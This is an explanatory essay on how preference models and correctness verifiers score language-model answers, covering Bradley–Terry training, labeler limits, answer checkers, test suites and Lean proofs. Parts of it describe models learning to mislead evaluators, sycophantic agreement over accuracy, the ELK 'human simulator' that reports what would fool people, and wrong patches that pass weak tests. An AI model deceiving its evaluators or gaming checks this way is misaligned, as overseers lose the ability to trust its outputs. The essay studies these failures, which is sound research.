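# Preference models, correctness verifiers and the cost of confusing them

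## What the two kinds of scorer measure

Developers of language models need to judge far more answers than people can read, so they use software to judge most of them. A scorer is any program or model that gives an answer a number or a verdict. One common kind, the preference model, predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Another, the verifier, is meant to determine whether an answer is correct. The two often agree, because people usually prefer right answers to wrong ones. When they disagree, a developer who uses a preference model as a verifier will favour wrong answers that people like.

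A school arithmetic problem shows the difference. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 such problems. One asks how many cookies each person gets if Beth bakes four batches of two dozen and 16 people share them equally. Suppose a model gives two answers (both invented here). Answer A restates the problem, works through it under tidy headings, calculates that four batches make 48 cookies, divides by 16 to get 3, and checks that 16 × 3 = 48. Answer B is just "4 × 24 = 96. 96 / 16 = 6."

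Answer A is wrong because it counted one dozen per batch. The arithmetic in its closing check is correct, but the check comes after the mistake and doesn't catch it. Real models write answers like this. In *RewardBench 2*, a test set for scorers, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) give a question about a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. One model's answer presents a numbered analysis, states at step six that 80° is greater than 90°, and concludes that the triangle is obtuse.

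A preference model scores each answer to the cookie question, giving, say, 2.0 to answer A and 1.0 to answer B. The higher score for A predicts that people who see both answers will pick A more often. A verifier with an answer key extracts the 3 from answer A and the 6 from answer B, compares each with the key, and returns 0 for A and 1 for B, regardless of the headings.

### How a preference model learns its scores

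Preference models are trained on human choices. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues gave hired labelers pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and recorded which one they picked. The team then took a language model, added a small layer that outputs a single number, and trained the result to predict the picks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, applied the method to general requests. Its labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

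To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden strength $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another depends on the gap between their strengths:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

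Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. For one pair, with $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one, Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, derives the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

With the invented scores above, the gap is 1, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a person picks A. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B. If they pick B, training pushes the two scores toward each other.

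Suppose that 73 of every 100 labelers pick A, because it looks careful and they do not redo the sum. The average training loss is then lowest when A scores about one point above B, so a preference model that fits these votes perfectly will rank the wrong answer first.

The scores also have no fixed zero. Adding 100 to both leaves the gap at 1, so the probability and the loss don't change. Since every training pair holds two answers to the same prompt, the constant can differ from one prompt to the next. A 3 on one question and a 1 on another therefore need not mean that the first answer is better. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device". Developers who want a zero have to choose one. The InstructGPT team shifted its scores so that answers written by the labelers averaged 0, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same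 with their reference summaries. A positive score then means that an answer is predicted to please more than the average reference, but no score on this scale indicates that the answer is correct.

To give the score a fixed zero, Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose letting labelers reject every answer on offer and setting the score of that rejection to 0. A positive score then means that labelers would tend to take the answer over nothing. This repairs a defect, since scores from a model trained only on pairs do not distinguish a good answer from the least bad of a poor batch. But the zero marks what labelers will accept, and a labeler who believes answer A will accept it even if it is wrong.

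### What a verifier returns

The simplest verifier is a rule. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used such rules to train *Tülu 3*, a set of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI. For GSM8K, they extracted the final number from each answer and compared it with the key, giving a reward of 10 for a match and 0 otherwise. For requests such as "use no commas", they wrote a function to check each type of constraint. Verifiers can also run code against a set of tests, and a proof checker can accept or reject a formal mathematical proof.

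Verifiers can be learned too. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K training problem, labelled each one 1 or 0 by whether its final answer matched the key, and trained a language model to output the probability $p$ that a solution is correct. The loss is $-\log p$ for a correct solution and $-\log(1-p)$ for an incorrect one. Each solution has its own label, so training doesn't require comparing solutions. Adding a constant to the raw scores changes the probabilities and therefore the loss, which fixes the scale so that 0.5 means even odds of being correct, though the probabilities may be less reliable on unfamiliar problems. The label covers only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning still counts as correct.

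### Correctness, human verdict and predicted verdict

Giving three quantities separate names clears up much of the confusion about scorers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) defines them as follows.

- $R^*$ is what the developer truly wants, here correctness.
- $R^{\text{human}}$ is the verdict of a human evaluator, typically one person with limited time.
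- $R^{\text{train}}$ is the automatic stand-in for that verdict, usually a model trained on human choices.

For answer A, $R^*$ is 0. A hurried reader may well approve it, which makes $R^{\text{human}}$ equal to 1, and a good preference model will predict that approval.

The distance between $R^{\text{train}}$ and $R^{\text{human}}$ is prediction error, and more votes or a larger network can shrink it. Neither shrinks the distance between $R^{\text{human}}$ and $R^*$, which depends on what evaluators can notice in the time they have. Wen and colleagues measured both distances for programming problems. Their evaluators had ten minutes per program and, in a pilot study, wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests each. To imitate them, the researchers built a stand-in that approved any program passing the two simplest tests from the problem's full set. Its verdicts correlated with the human evaluators'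 verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one human and another. True correctness, which the team defined as passing every test, predicted the human verdicts less well, with a correlation of 0.49.

Human judgments also depend on what labelers are told to look for. The InstructGPT team told its labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, so the same people's labels measured different things at each stage. Even under one set of instructions, they agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues recall an earlier project in which labelers liked summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. In response, they trained and monitored labelers more closely, and reached 77% agreement between labelers and researchers. When human approval can serve as evidence of correctness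 depends largely on how labelers are instructed, trained and monitored.

$R^*$ is seldom directly available, so testers use a gold label, the best available record of whether an answer is correct. Gold labels contain errors. Cobbe and colleagues print an example without remarking on it. Tina has 36 sodas, and the six people at her party, including Tina, drink 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5 of them, which leaves 14. The published solution adds an unexplained 3 to the number drunk and gives 11. A verifier that uses this solution as its key will reject 14 and accept 11. The GSM8K team estimated that fewer than 2% of its problems contain errors serious enough to make them unusable, so such cases are rare, but a verifier's verdict is still a measurement of $R^*$ and can be wrong.

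### Three uses of a score

The most direct use of either scorer is to select an answer. In best-of-N, a system samples N answers to one prompt, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one, without changing the model that wrote them. Cobbe and colleagues used N = 100 with their learned verifier, and a preference model can be used in the same way.

Scores can also train the model that writes the answers, which is then called the policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, developers collect human comparisons, fit a preference model to them, and then adjust the policy so that its answers score higher. The quantity they maximise is, on average over prompts and answers,

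$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from that model. Lambert and colleagues gave the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to the same procedure with $r(x,y)$ replaced by a verifier's output. The rest of the objective is unchanged.

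Scorers are also used to rank whole models. Ranking by approval produces a win rate, while ranking with a verifier produces the share of problems each model solves. In the InstructGPT paper, for example, labelers preferred the largest model's answers to those of its predecessor, GPT-3, 85% of the time.

Preference model scores have no fixed zero, but this does little harm in any of these uses. Picking the top answer requires only a ranking. Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change which policy is best, and the constant cancels when two models are compared on the same prompts. This may be why the defect is easy to overlook. It matters when someone needs to know whether the top answer is correct, which can't be determined from the score.

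### The labels decide what a learned scorer measures

A preference model and a learned verifier can use the same network, a language model with a small layer on top, and even the same loss. Lambert traces much of the confusion in this literature to papers that took correct and incorrect answers to the same problem, labeled them "chosen" and "rejected" respectively, and trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. The result is a Bradley–Terry model, and its scores are still relative. But because the labels come from an answer key rather than human votes, the scores estimate which answer matches the key, not which one people like.

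Malik and colleagues give an idea of how much the training data matters. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two public collections of pairs and tested how often each resulting scorer picked the one good answer out of four. The scorer trained on the Tülu collection got 75.4% on factual accuracy and 76.2% on "focus", meaning whether an answer stays on the question. The one trained on the Skywork collection got 62.5% and 92.3%. Neither collection consists purely of votes or of answer keys, so this is only a loose comparison of the two kinds of label. On mathematics, the choice of underlying model mattered more than the choice of data. The labels determine what a scorer is trained to favour, but the underlying model's ability limits how often it picks the right answer.

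Many current scorers are meant to measure both preference and correctness. *RightDiff* (2026) trains on about 109,000 pairs drawn from general conversation, correct and faulty steps in mathematics, and working and deliberately broken programs. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts its training data into "Preference" and "Correctness" and finds that different reasoning habits help with each. Its scorer writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Teaching it only to cover many criteria raised its accuracy on preference tests from 68.2% to 69.3% but lowered it on correctness tests from 72.2% to 70.2%. Teaching it only to work through the problem first lowered preference accuracy to 65.9% and raised correctness accuracy to 72.8%. These shifts are small, but an overall average would have hidden most of them.

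A dataset's subject doesn't reliably indicate what its labels measure. *Themis* (2026), a project on scorers for code, includes about a thousand pairs of answers to mathematics problems, filtered so that both answers in a pair reach the same result. The chosen and rejected answers differ in style. A scorer trained only on these pairs would not learn which results are right, even though all its training data was about mathematics.

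The term "reward model" does not distinguish the two kinds of scorer, because it covers any learned scorer used to select or train on answers, whatever its labels were. Cobbe and colleagues called their scorer a verifier, but Lambert's textbook lists it under "outcome reward models". *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad et al., 2026) first describes reward models as products of human preference data, in contrast to rule-based verifiers, but later uses the same term for a language model trained on verifiable rewards. Some teams keep the two apart. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a training system that sends tasks with a known answer to a verifier and open-ended tasks to a preference model.

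An LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade answers, needs no new labels because its instructions partly replace them. Lambert reproduces a widely used prompt that lists six criteria for the judge to weigh: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Accuracy is only one of these, and answer A would do well on several of the others.

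## When human approval is evidence of correctness

Approval labels are evidence of correctness only if the task has a right answer and the labelers could have recognised it. A wedding toast has no right answer. Once we know which draft the couple's friends prefer, there is little more to find out, so a preference model is a sensible scorer. The cookie problem does have one, and any adult who redoes the sum will find it. Whether two medicines are safe to take together also has a right answer, but few labelers can tell which of two fluent paragraphs contains it, so their votes show which paragraph sounded right to them.

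Many requests mix these cases. A good reply to someone planning a weekend in Lisbon has a pleasant tone, which a labeler can judge at once, and gives a museum's correct opening hours, which the labeler could look up but probably won't. The labeler's approval is therefore good evidence that the tone is pleasant but weak evidence that the hours are correct.

### What labelers need in order to judge

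Human approval tracks correctness best when labelers have the time and knowledge to check an answer, can see its errors, and have no stake in which answer wins.

Ordinary readers can see most of what matters when judging hate speech. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), six paid German speakers labeled material from TikTok, and an expert then relabeled 120 items without seeing their labels. The expert agreed with the majority label on 88.3% of the items, and on 96.3% of those where the labels had been unanimous.

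Factual errors are harder to see than refusals because readers have to look facts up. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, most of them written by language models. A different group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Crowdworkers also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement).

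The same team then had models answer in a cautious or an assertive tone, and checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the tone was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers concede that their own labels are not strictly unbiased, but general carelessness among crowdworkers would not make the two error counts move in opposite directions.

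Developers can partly make up for annotators' lack of time and expertise. *PlaylistEval* (2026) tests models that judge answers about very long videos, which its annotators could not reasonably watch in full. It used a model to retrieve the key moments for them and underlined the differences between the two answers. With that help, annotators preferred the intended winner in 93.0% of individual ratings. They would have missed any error outside the retrieved moments, but this is still a good result on a task they would have struggled with unaided.

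Showing labelers the right answer is more direct. In an audit for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators with degrees in science or engineering saw a reference answer beside each pair of responses. They were told to put correctness first and to consider length, fluency and formatting only to break ties. They could also declare both responses bad. Votes collected this way are much closer to a verifier's labels than to ordinary preferences, but the method requires a reference answer.

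Sometimes people have to check each claim from scratch. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) had three annotators read the evidence for each claim and record the passage that settled it, at about $7.50 per claim. Two more people relabelled 50 of the claims, and all the label sets agreed on 94% of them. These two were shown the recorded passages, so the check tested how people interpret the evidence but not whether they would have found it. A long answer can contain dozens of claims, which partly explains why developers collect votes instead.

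Even an unlimited budget for checking would not remove a labeler's stake in the answer. For example, someone who asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister is badly placed to judge a reply that says no. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that people reward agreement more consistently than correction, especially when the correction threatens their identity, status or existing beliefs. Measurements of this effect are more mixed than the argument suggests.

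### When polish outweighs correctness

Labelers who can't see the errors still have to choose, and they choose on what they can see. That need not mean they ignore correctness. Suppose a preference model has learned from their votes to compute

$$r = 1 \times \text{correct} + 0.8 \times \text{polish}$$

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and polish is a rating of how careful and fluent the answer looks. One right answer is competing with one wrong answer, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the odds.

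| Polish of the two answers | Score of right answer minus score of wrong answer | Predicted chance that a person picks the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.0 | 73% |
| Wrong answer is 2 units more polished | 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 | 35% |
| Right answer is 2 units more polished | 1 + 1.6 = 2.6 | 93% |

Above 1.25 units of polish, the wrong answer scores higher than the correct one, so a system that returns the top-scoring answer will return the wrong one every time rather than 65% of the time.

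Pooling independent votes improves accuracy when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and reduces it when each is more likely to be wrong. If five people vote independently and each has a 73% chance of picking the right answer, their majority is right about 87% of the time. If each has a 35% chance, their majority is right only about 24% of the time.

The scorer in this example could do very well in testing, because correct answers are often better written and it would seldom misjudge such pairs. Some benchmarks therefore match the style of the answers they compare. The scorer can fail when good writing is no longer a sign of correctness, for example when a model writes every answer equally well or a policy has learned to convince its evaluators.

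### Convincing falsehoods

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) paired truthful responses with sycophantic ones. They collected 266 misconceptions, from "sound can travel through a vacuum" to "probability density at a given point can never exceed one", which is much harder to spot. In each test, a user states a misconception and asks for comment, and the sycophantic response agrees, putting the user's approval ahead of accuracy. To make the sycophantic responses as convincing as they could, the researchers prompted a model to deceive, sampled 4,096 attempts and kept the one that a preference model scored highest.

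The researchers then scored the responses with the preference model behind Claude 2, an assistant that Anthropic released in 2023. It rated the sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates the problem, because the bare corrections were single sentences such as "I don't think that's right," which a reader might reasonably find unhelpful even if true. A fairer comparison was with a paragraph explaining why the user was mistaken. The preference model usually scored that paragraph higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it preferred the sycophantic response 45% of the time.

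Five crowdworkers judged the same kind of pair for each misconception and were told not to look anything up. They tended to choose the truthful explanation, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of them was the user who held the belief, so they had no obvious stake in it, but they lacked expertise and the means to check.

The experiment is a stress test and does not estimate how often labelers go wrong in ordinary work. The falsehoods had been selected for persuasiveness and the truthful paragraphs apparently had not, so the design built in a difference in polish. The researchers also acknowledge that some of their misconceptions may be true. Within those limits, the result matches the worked example in showing that labels that favour truth overall can still favour a sufficiently well-written falsehood.

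Sharma and colleagues also used the Claude 2 preference model to choose from 4,096 responses by a model prompted to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the chosen response was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. An ideal scorer, which picks a truthful response whenever one exists, would have chosen a sycophantic one about 25% of the time. So in roughly half the cases, a truthful response was available but the preference model ranked a false one above it. The preference model did better when the researchers began the conversation with a request for factual accuracy. The network evidently already contained some of the information needed to favour the truth, but the ordinary score gave it too little weight.

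In ordinary preference data, people tend to favor responses that are truthful and responses that match the user's beliefs, but neither preference is very strong. Researchers asked GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used these comparisons in a logistic regression to predict which response people had chosen. It predicted correctly on 71.3% of new pairs, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of being chosen, and truthfulness also raised a response's chances. No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points.

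### Style biases that people do not share

Some biases in a preference model do not come from the people it imitates. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Longer answers often contain more, so a correlation between length and score would be weak evidence of bias. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite each answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to take that feature back out. Because both versions had been through the rewriter, they differed mainly in the feature under test.

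For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The team compared the majority verdicts with the choices of four reward models and of three commercial models used as LLM judges. The automatic scorers' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. Averaged over the five features, which include padding and vagueness, a strong reward model tended to favour responses with more of the feature (a correlation of +0.36), while people slightly favoured those with less (−0.12).

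Disagreement varied widely around the average. The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and jargon, but on only about 15% for list formatting, because people liked the lists too. On sycophancy, people favoured the flattering version in about 50% of pairs. The reward models favoured it about as often, but the LLM judges did so in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

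The training data is a plausible cause. All four reward models were trained on the Skywork collection. In a sample of 2,500 of its pairs, when only one answer used jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time. For list formatting, the figure was 65.5%. A labeler may have preferred the answer with jargon because it was more thorough, but the label doesn't record the reason, and a network can lower its training loss by rewarding the jargon itself.

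These biases are errors in predicting people's judgments, so developers can try to reduce them with better training pairs, using ordinary people's judgments as the standard. That would not work on the hard misconceptions, where people's own judgments are wrong. The study also measured only agreement with people, not how often the favoured version was factually wrong.

### Where labels reward agreement

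If labelers generally preferred agreement, approval labels would be suspect wherever a user states an opinion. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this preference in three public datasets and found that it was much less consistent. The team, mostly at Meta, used a language model to rate how far each response agreed with the user, from strong challenge to explicit validation, and to judge whether the user's claim was valid. On 299 examples, the model's labels for whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human labelers 92% of the time.

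Their measure is the share of pairs in which labelers preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. A positive figure means labelers chose the more agreeable response more often.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
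| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

When the user's claim is valid, agreeing is the correct response, and labelers picked it more often than not. This supports using approval labels as evidence of correctness. Much of the apparent preference for flattery in the overall figures comes from these cases. Ties were also the most common result in all three datasets, reaching 69.8% of pairs in Community Alignment.

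The datasets diverge in the bottom row. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of a public website who judge replies to their own prompts. HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues analysed, comes from crowdworkers told to choose as if they had written the request. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The preference for agreeing with bad moral or personal claims is strongest among people judging replies to their own prompts, as one would expect if a stake in the answer distorts judgment. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the responses, so the comparison can't isolate that cause. The effect of raising the stakes of the claim also varies by dataset. Between low-stakes and high-stakes claims, the margin rose from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena and fell from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF.

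Given these results, it is more useful for developers to audit a dataset by type of claim than to ask whether "human feedback" is sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn about the rows that look healthy. A dataset full of valid claims rewards agreement for good reasons, but a model trained on it might still learn that agreement is rewarded whether or not a claim is valid. They audited the labels and did not train a model on them, so this remains a conjecture.

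Grading instructions can push a model towards agreeing with users even when no person votes on its responses. In another experiment, the same team picked 20 values likely to cause trouble, such as supportiveness, and had a model write a grading rubric for each. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained with judges that used these rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% under rubrics that favoured the opposite values. The difference is modest, especially since the values were selected to produce it, and values picked at random moved the rate in both directions.

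Sycophancy in a finished model is weaker evidence of faulty training labels than it may seem. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four recent models factual questions together with a false claim about the answer. The models adopted the claim more often when the prompt attributed it to a credible outside source than when the prompt attributed it to the user. They also deferred to the user about as much when told that only a private grader would see the reply as when told that the user would. This suggests that part of the behaviour is a general tendency to accept whatever the prompt contains. The labels could still be at fault, since approval training could instil a habit of deference that persists whoever is reading. But because a model's sycophancy has other possible causes, anyone who suspects the labels should examine them directly.

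### Reporting the truth and reporting what people would believe

The deeper difficulty is that accurate labels may not be enough either. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, makes this argument using a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor uses camera footage and a planned sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People approve or reject plans based on the predicted footage. They would therefore approve a plan that lets a thief take the diamond while a doctored camera still shows it in place.

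To predict the doctored footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent that the camera has been tampered with. The natural remedy is to add a second component, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers would train the reporter on simple situations where people are certain of the answer, and hope it stays accurate in complicated ones.

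At least two different reporters would pass that training. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal representation of the room into an answer. The "human simulator" answers with its prediction of what a person would conclude from the footage. Wherever people judge correctly, the two give the same answers and so have the same training loss. They differ only when the footage would fool a person, and developers have no reliable labels for those cases.

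Labelling mistakes favour the simulator over the translator. Suppose people misjudge 2% of the training cases, in ways that are predictable from what they can see. A perfect simulator matches every label because it reproduces those mistakes. Training penalises a perfect translator on the same 2% of cases, because its correct answers don't match the labels.

A preference model is a human simulator by design. A learned verifier can become one too if its labels came from human judgment. It can match every label on problems people can check and still have learned what convinces people rather than what is correct. Testing it on more problems of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

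Christiano and colleagues are looking for a training method that works even in the worst case, but they say it is not obvious whether training would produce the simulator or the translator. The translator might be easier to learn, since the predictor has already inferred what is going on. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites some encouraging evidence. Several studies have found signals inside language models that track whether a statement is true, even when the text is misleading. In others, a strong model trained on a weaker model's faulty labels avoided some of the errors but copied others. Systematic errors such as sycophancy are the most likely to be copied, because a simple rule ("agree") fits many labels at once.

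Attempts to penalise the simulator have had problems. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, on the assumption that a simulator would ignore that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter could use the state only as a source of random numbers for choosing among the possibilities that a human would consider consistent with the footage, so its answers would vary without being any more truthful.

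Harris and colleagues tried telling a model how unreliable its evaluator was. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The reward for endorsing a wrong sum ranged from half to one and a half times the reward for rejecting it, and the prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. At test time, the prompt described an evaluator who could not be swayed, a level not used in training. The model endorsed 21.6% of wrong sums on average, against 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. In three of the nine training runs, the model failed to learn the behaviour. One-digit sums are also very different from the problems people worry about, and the method requires developers to know how their labels are unreliable.

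### Correct answers that do not help

A developer who abandoned approval and rewarded correctness alone would sometimes discard what users need. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, gave 126 people multi-step mathematics and trivia questions with step-by-step plans written by language models. For each of 300 questions, participants first saw two plans and picked the one they expected to help more. The researchers then assigned them one of the two at random and recorded whether they answered correctly on the first try and how long they took. The researchers adjusted for each person's skill, so that a plan did not look good merely because an able person had used it.

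Human approval poorly predicted which plan was more helpful. The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52.0% of mathematics questions and 55.7% of trivia questions, where chance would give 50%. Six reward models picked the more helpful plan between 50.7% and 60.0% of the time. People also didn't reliably choose the plan that suited them individually, since they did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen.

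But checking the plans for correctness would not have solved the problem. One question asked for the average number of three-point baskets made by a basketball player who scored 345 points in 15 games, with 4 free throws and 5 two-point baskets in each. One plan calculated that she made 45 three-pointers in total and divided by 15. The other started from the 23 points she scored per game, subtracted 14 and divided the remaining 9 by 3. Both plans are valid and lead to 3. Most participants preferred the first, but only 30% of those who followed it answered correctly, while everyone who followed the second did. The researchers also reviewed 100 failed attempts by people and an AI agent using the 25 least helpful plans. Most failures came from carrying out a correct step badly, which a verifier checking the plan's steps would not have caught.

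Correctness labels would have caught some of the failures. In another pair, every participant preferred a neatly structured plan that led to a wrong answer over a correct plan that ended with a redundant instruction to round the result. The researchers also used an answer key to measure helpfulness, but applied it to what the user submitted instead of what the model wrote. The results therefore favour checking correctness after someone has used the answer, where that is affordable. The user study cost $4,000 for 300 questions.

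Grading by results can reward dishonesty. Kazeev and Phan, who want AI systems judged on outcomes instead of approval, point out that a patient given inflated confidence in a treatment may be more likely to stick to it. Scores based only on the patient's recovery would not distinguish an honest explanation from a beneficial lie, and a model trained on them would learn to tell such lies. Kazeev and Phan therefore treat honesty as a limit on what the model may do to improve outcomes, not as a quality to trade off against better outcomes.

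## Choosing or building a correctness verifier

Software can seldom check directly whether an answer is correct, so verifiers check something narrower, such as whether the final number matches an answer key or whether a program passes its tests. A developer choosing a verifier needs to know what this check misses and whether it tends to accept wrong answers (false positives) or reject right ones (false negatives).

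Researchers often report these errors as precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall, the share of right answers that the verifier accepts. Precision depends on the verifier and on how many of the incoming answers are right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a language model that checked answers to 500 competition mathematics problems. It accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. At those rates, if 80% of the incoming answers are right, about 91% of the answers it accepts will be right. If only 20% are right, the figure drops to 38%.

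### Matching the final answer

An answer checker extracts the final answer, for instance from a box the model was told to put it in, and strips out formatting. It then compares the result with a reference answer as text, as a number within some tolerance, or as a formula using algebra software. It doesn't check the rest of the response, so it will pass a solution to the cookie problem that reaches 6 through two errors that cancel out.

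Answer checkers rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, rule-based checkers have a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93 on mathematics. On general science questions, recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58. One team in the survey rechecked 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5% were correct. Most of the correct ones differed from the reference answer only in language, formatting or notation.

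*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) examines why checkers reject correct answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection is certainly an error. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two of the four were the same software library with different settings, and they disagreed on 49.9% of cases. Under the library's default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Most of the failures would be easy to fix. Real models do not produce these variations at the same rates, so the figures are useful for comparing checkers but do not estimate how many of a given model's correct answers would be rejected.

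Checkers sometimes crash instead of returning a verdict. One of Xin's checkers returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewritten answers but was right about all the others. Developers should log crashes separately, because a checker that crashes on wrong answers will otherwise appear to have rejected them.

The same checker also produced systematic false positives. It accepted any number within 0.01% of the reference, so it accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. The average false positive rate of 16.0% would be of almost no use to a developer trying to predict the rate on a particular set of problems.

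### Running tests

A verifier checks a program by running it on prepared inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. How the program is written doesn't affect the result, which avoids most formatting problems. But test suites tend to accept flawed programs, because they miss inputs that nobody thought to include and usually don't cover security or readability.

Weak tests let wrong code pass. When researchers gave HumanEval, a well-known set of short programming problems, 80 times as many tests, measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%. In SWE-bench Verified, models must fix real bugs in open-source software. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. That figure measures how many test suites are vulnerable to deliberate attack, and ordinary wrong patches will pass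 less often.

Tests added to strengthen a verifier can themselves be wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 cases in which a program passed a problem's original tests but failed an extended set. Only 47.6% of the programs were really wrong. In the remaining cases the extra tests rejected correct code, used invalid inputs, assumed a different convention or ran into resource limits. The team's first estimate was 68.8%, which fell as they refined their rules for what counted as an error. Treating the extended set as a gold label therefore overstates how often the original tests pass wrong programs. Tests written by language models need particular care. In another study in the survey, 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to repair weak suites were defective and rejected the reference solution.

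A careful team can get both error rates low. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes an audit of a verifier for scientific computing tasks. The audit used 400 valid variations of correct outputs and 800 corrupted ones. The verifier rejected six of the valid outputs (1.5%) and accepted three of the corrupted ones (0.4%). When the verifier was compared with human judgments on 200 of the cases, both error rates were 2.0%. These rates are far lower than most of the figures above, though the corruptions were artificial and a model's own mistakes could be harder to catch.

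### What a formal proof certifies

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from Lean's rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem holds exactly as written, and nobody needs to follow the argument to be confident of that. But the kernel cannot check whether this is the theorem someone meant to prove.

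Answer A to the cookie problem is based on one dozen cookies per batch instead of two. A model that made this mistake might write the problem in Lean as "(4 × 12) / 16 = 3". The statement is true and Lean will accept a proof of it, but the answer is still wrong.

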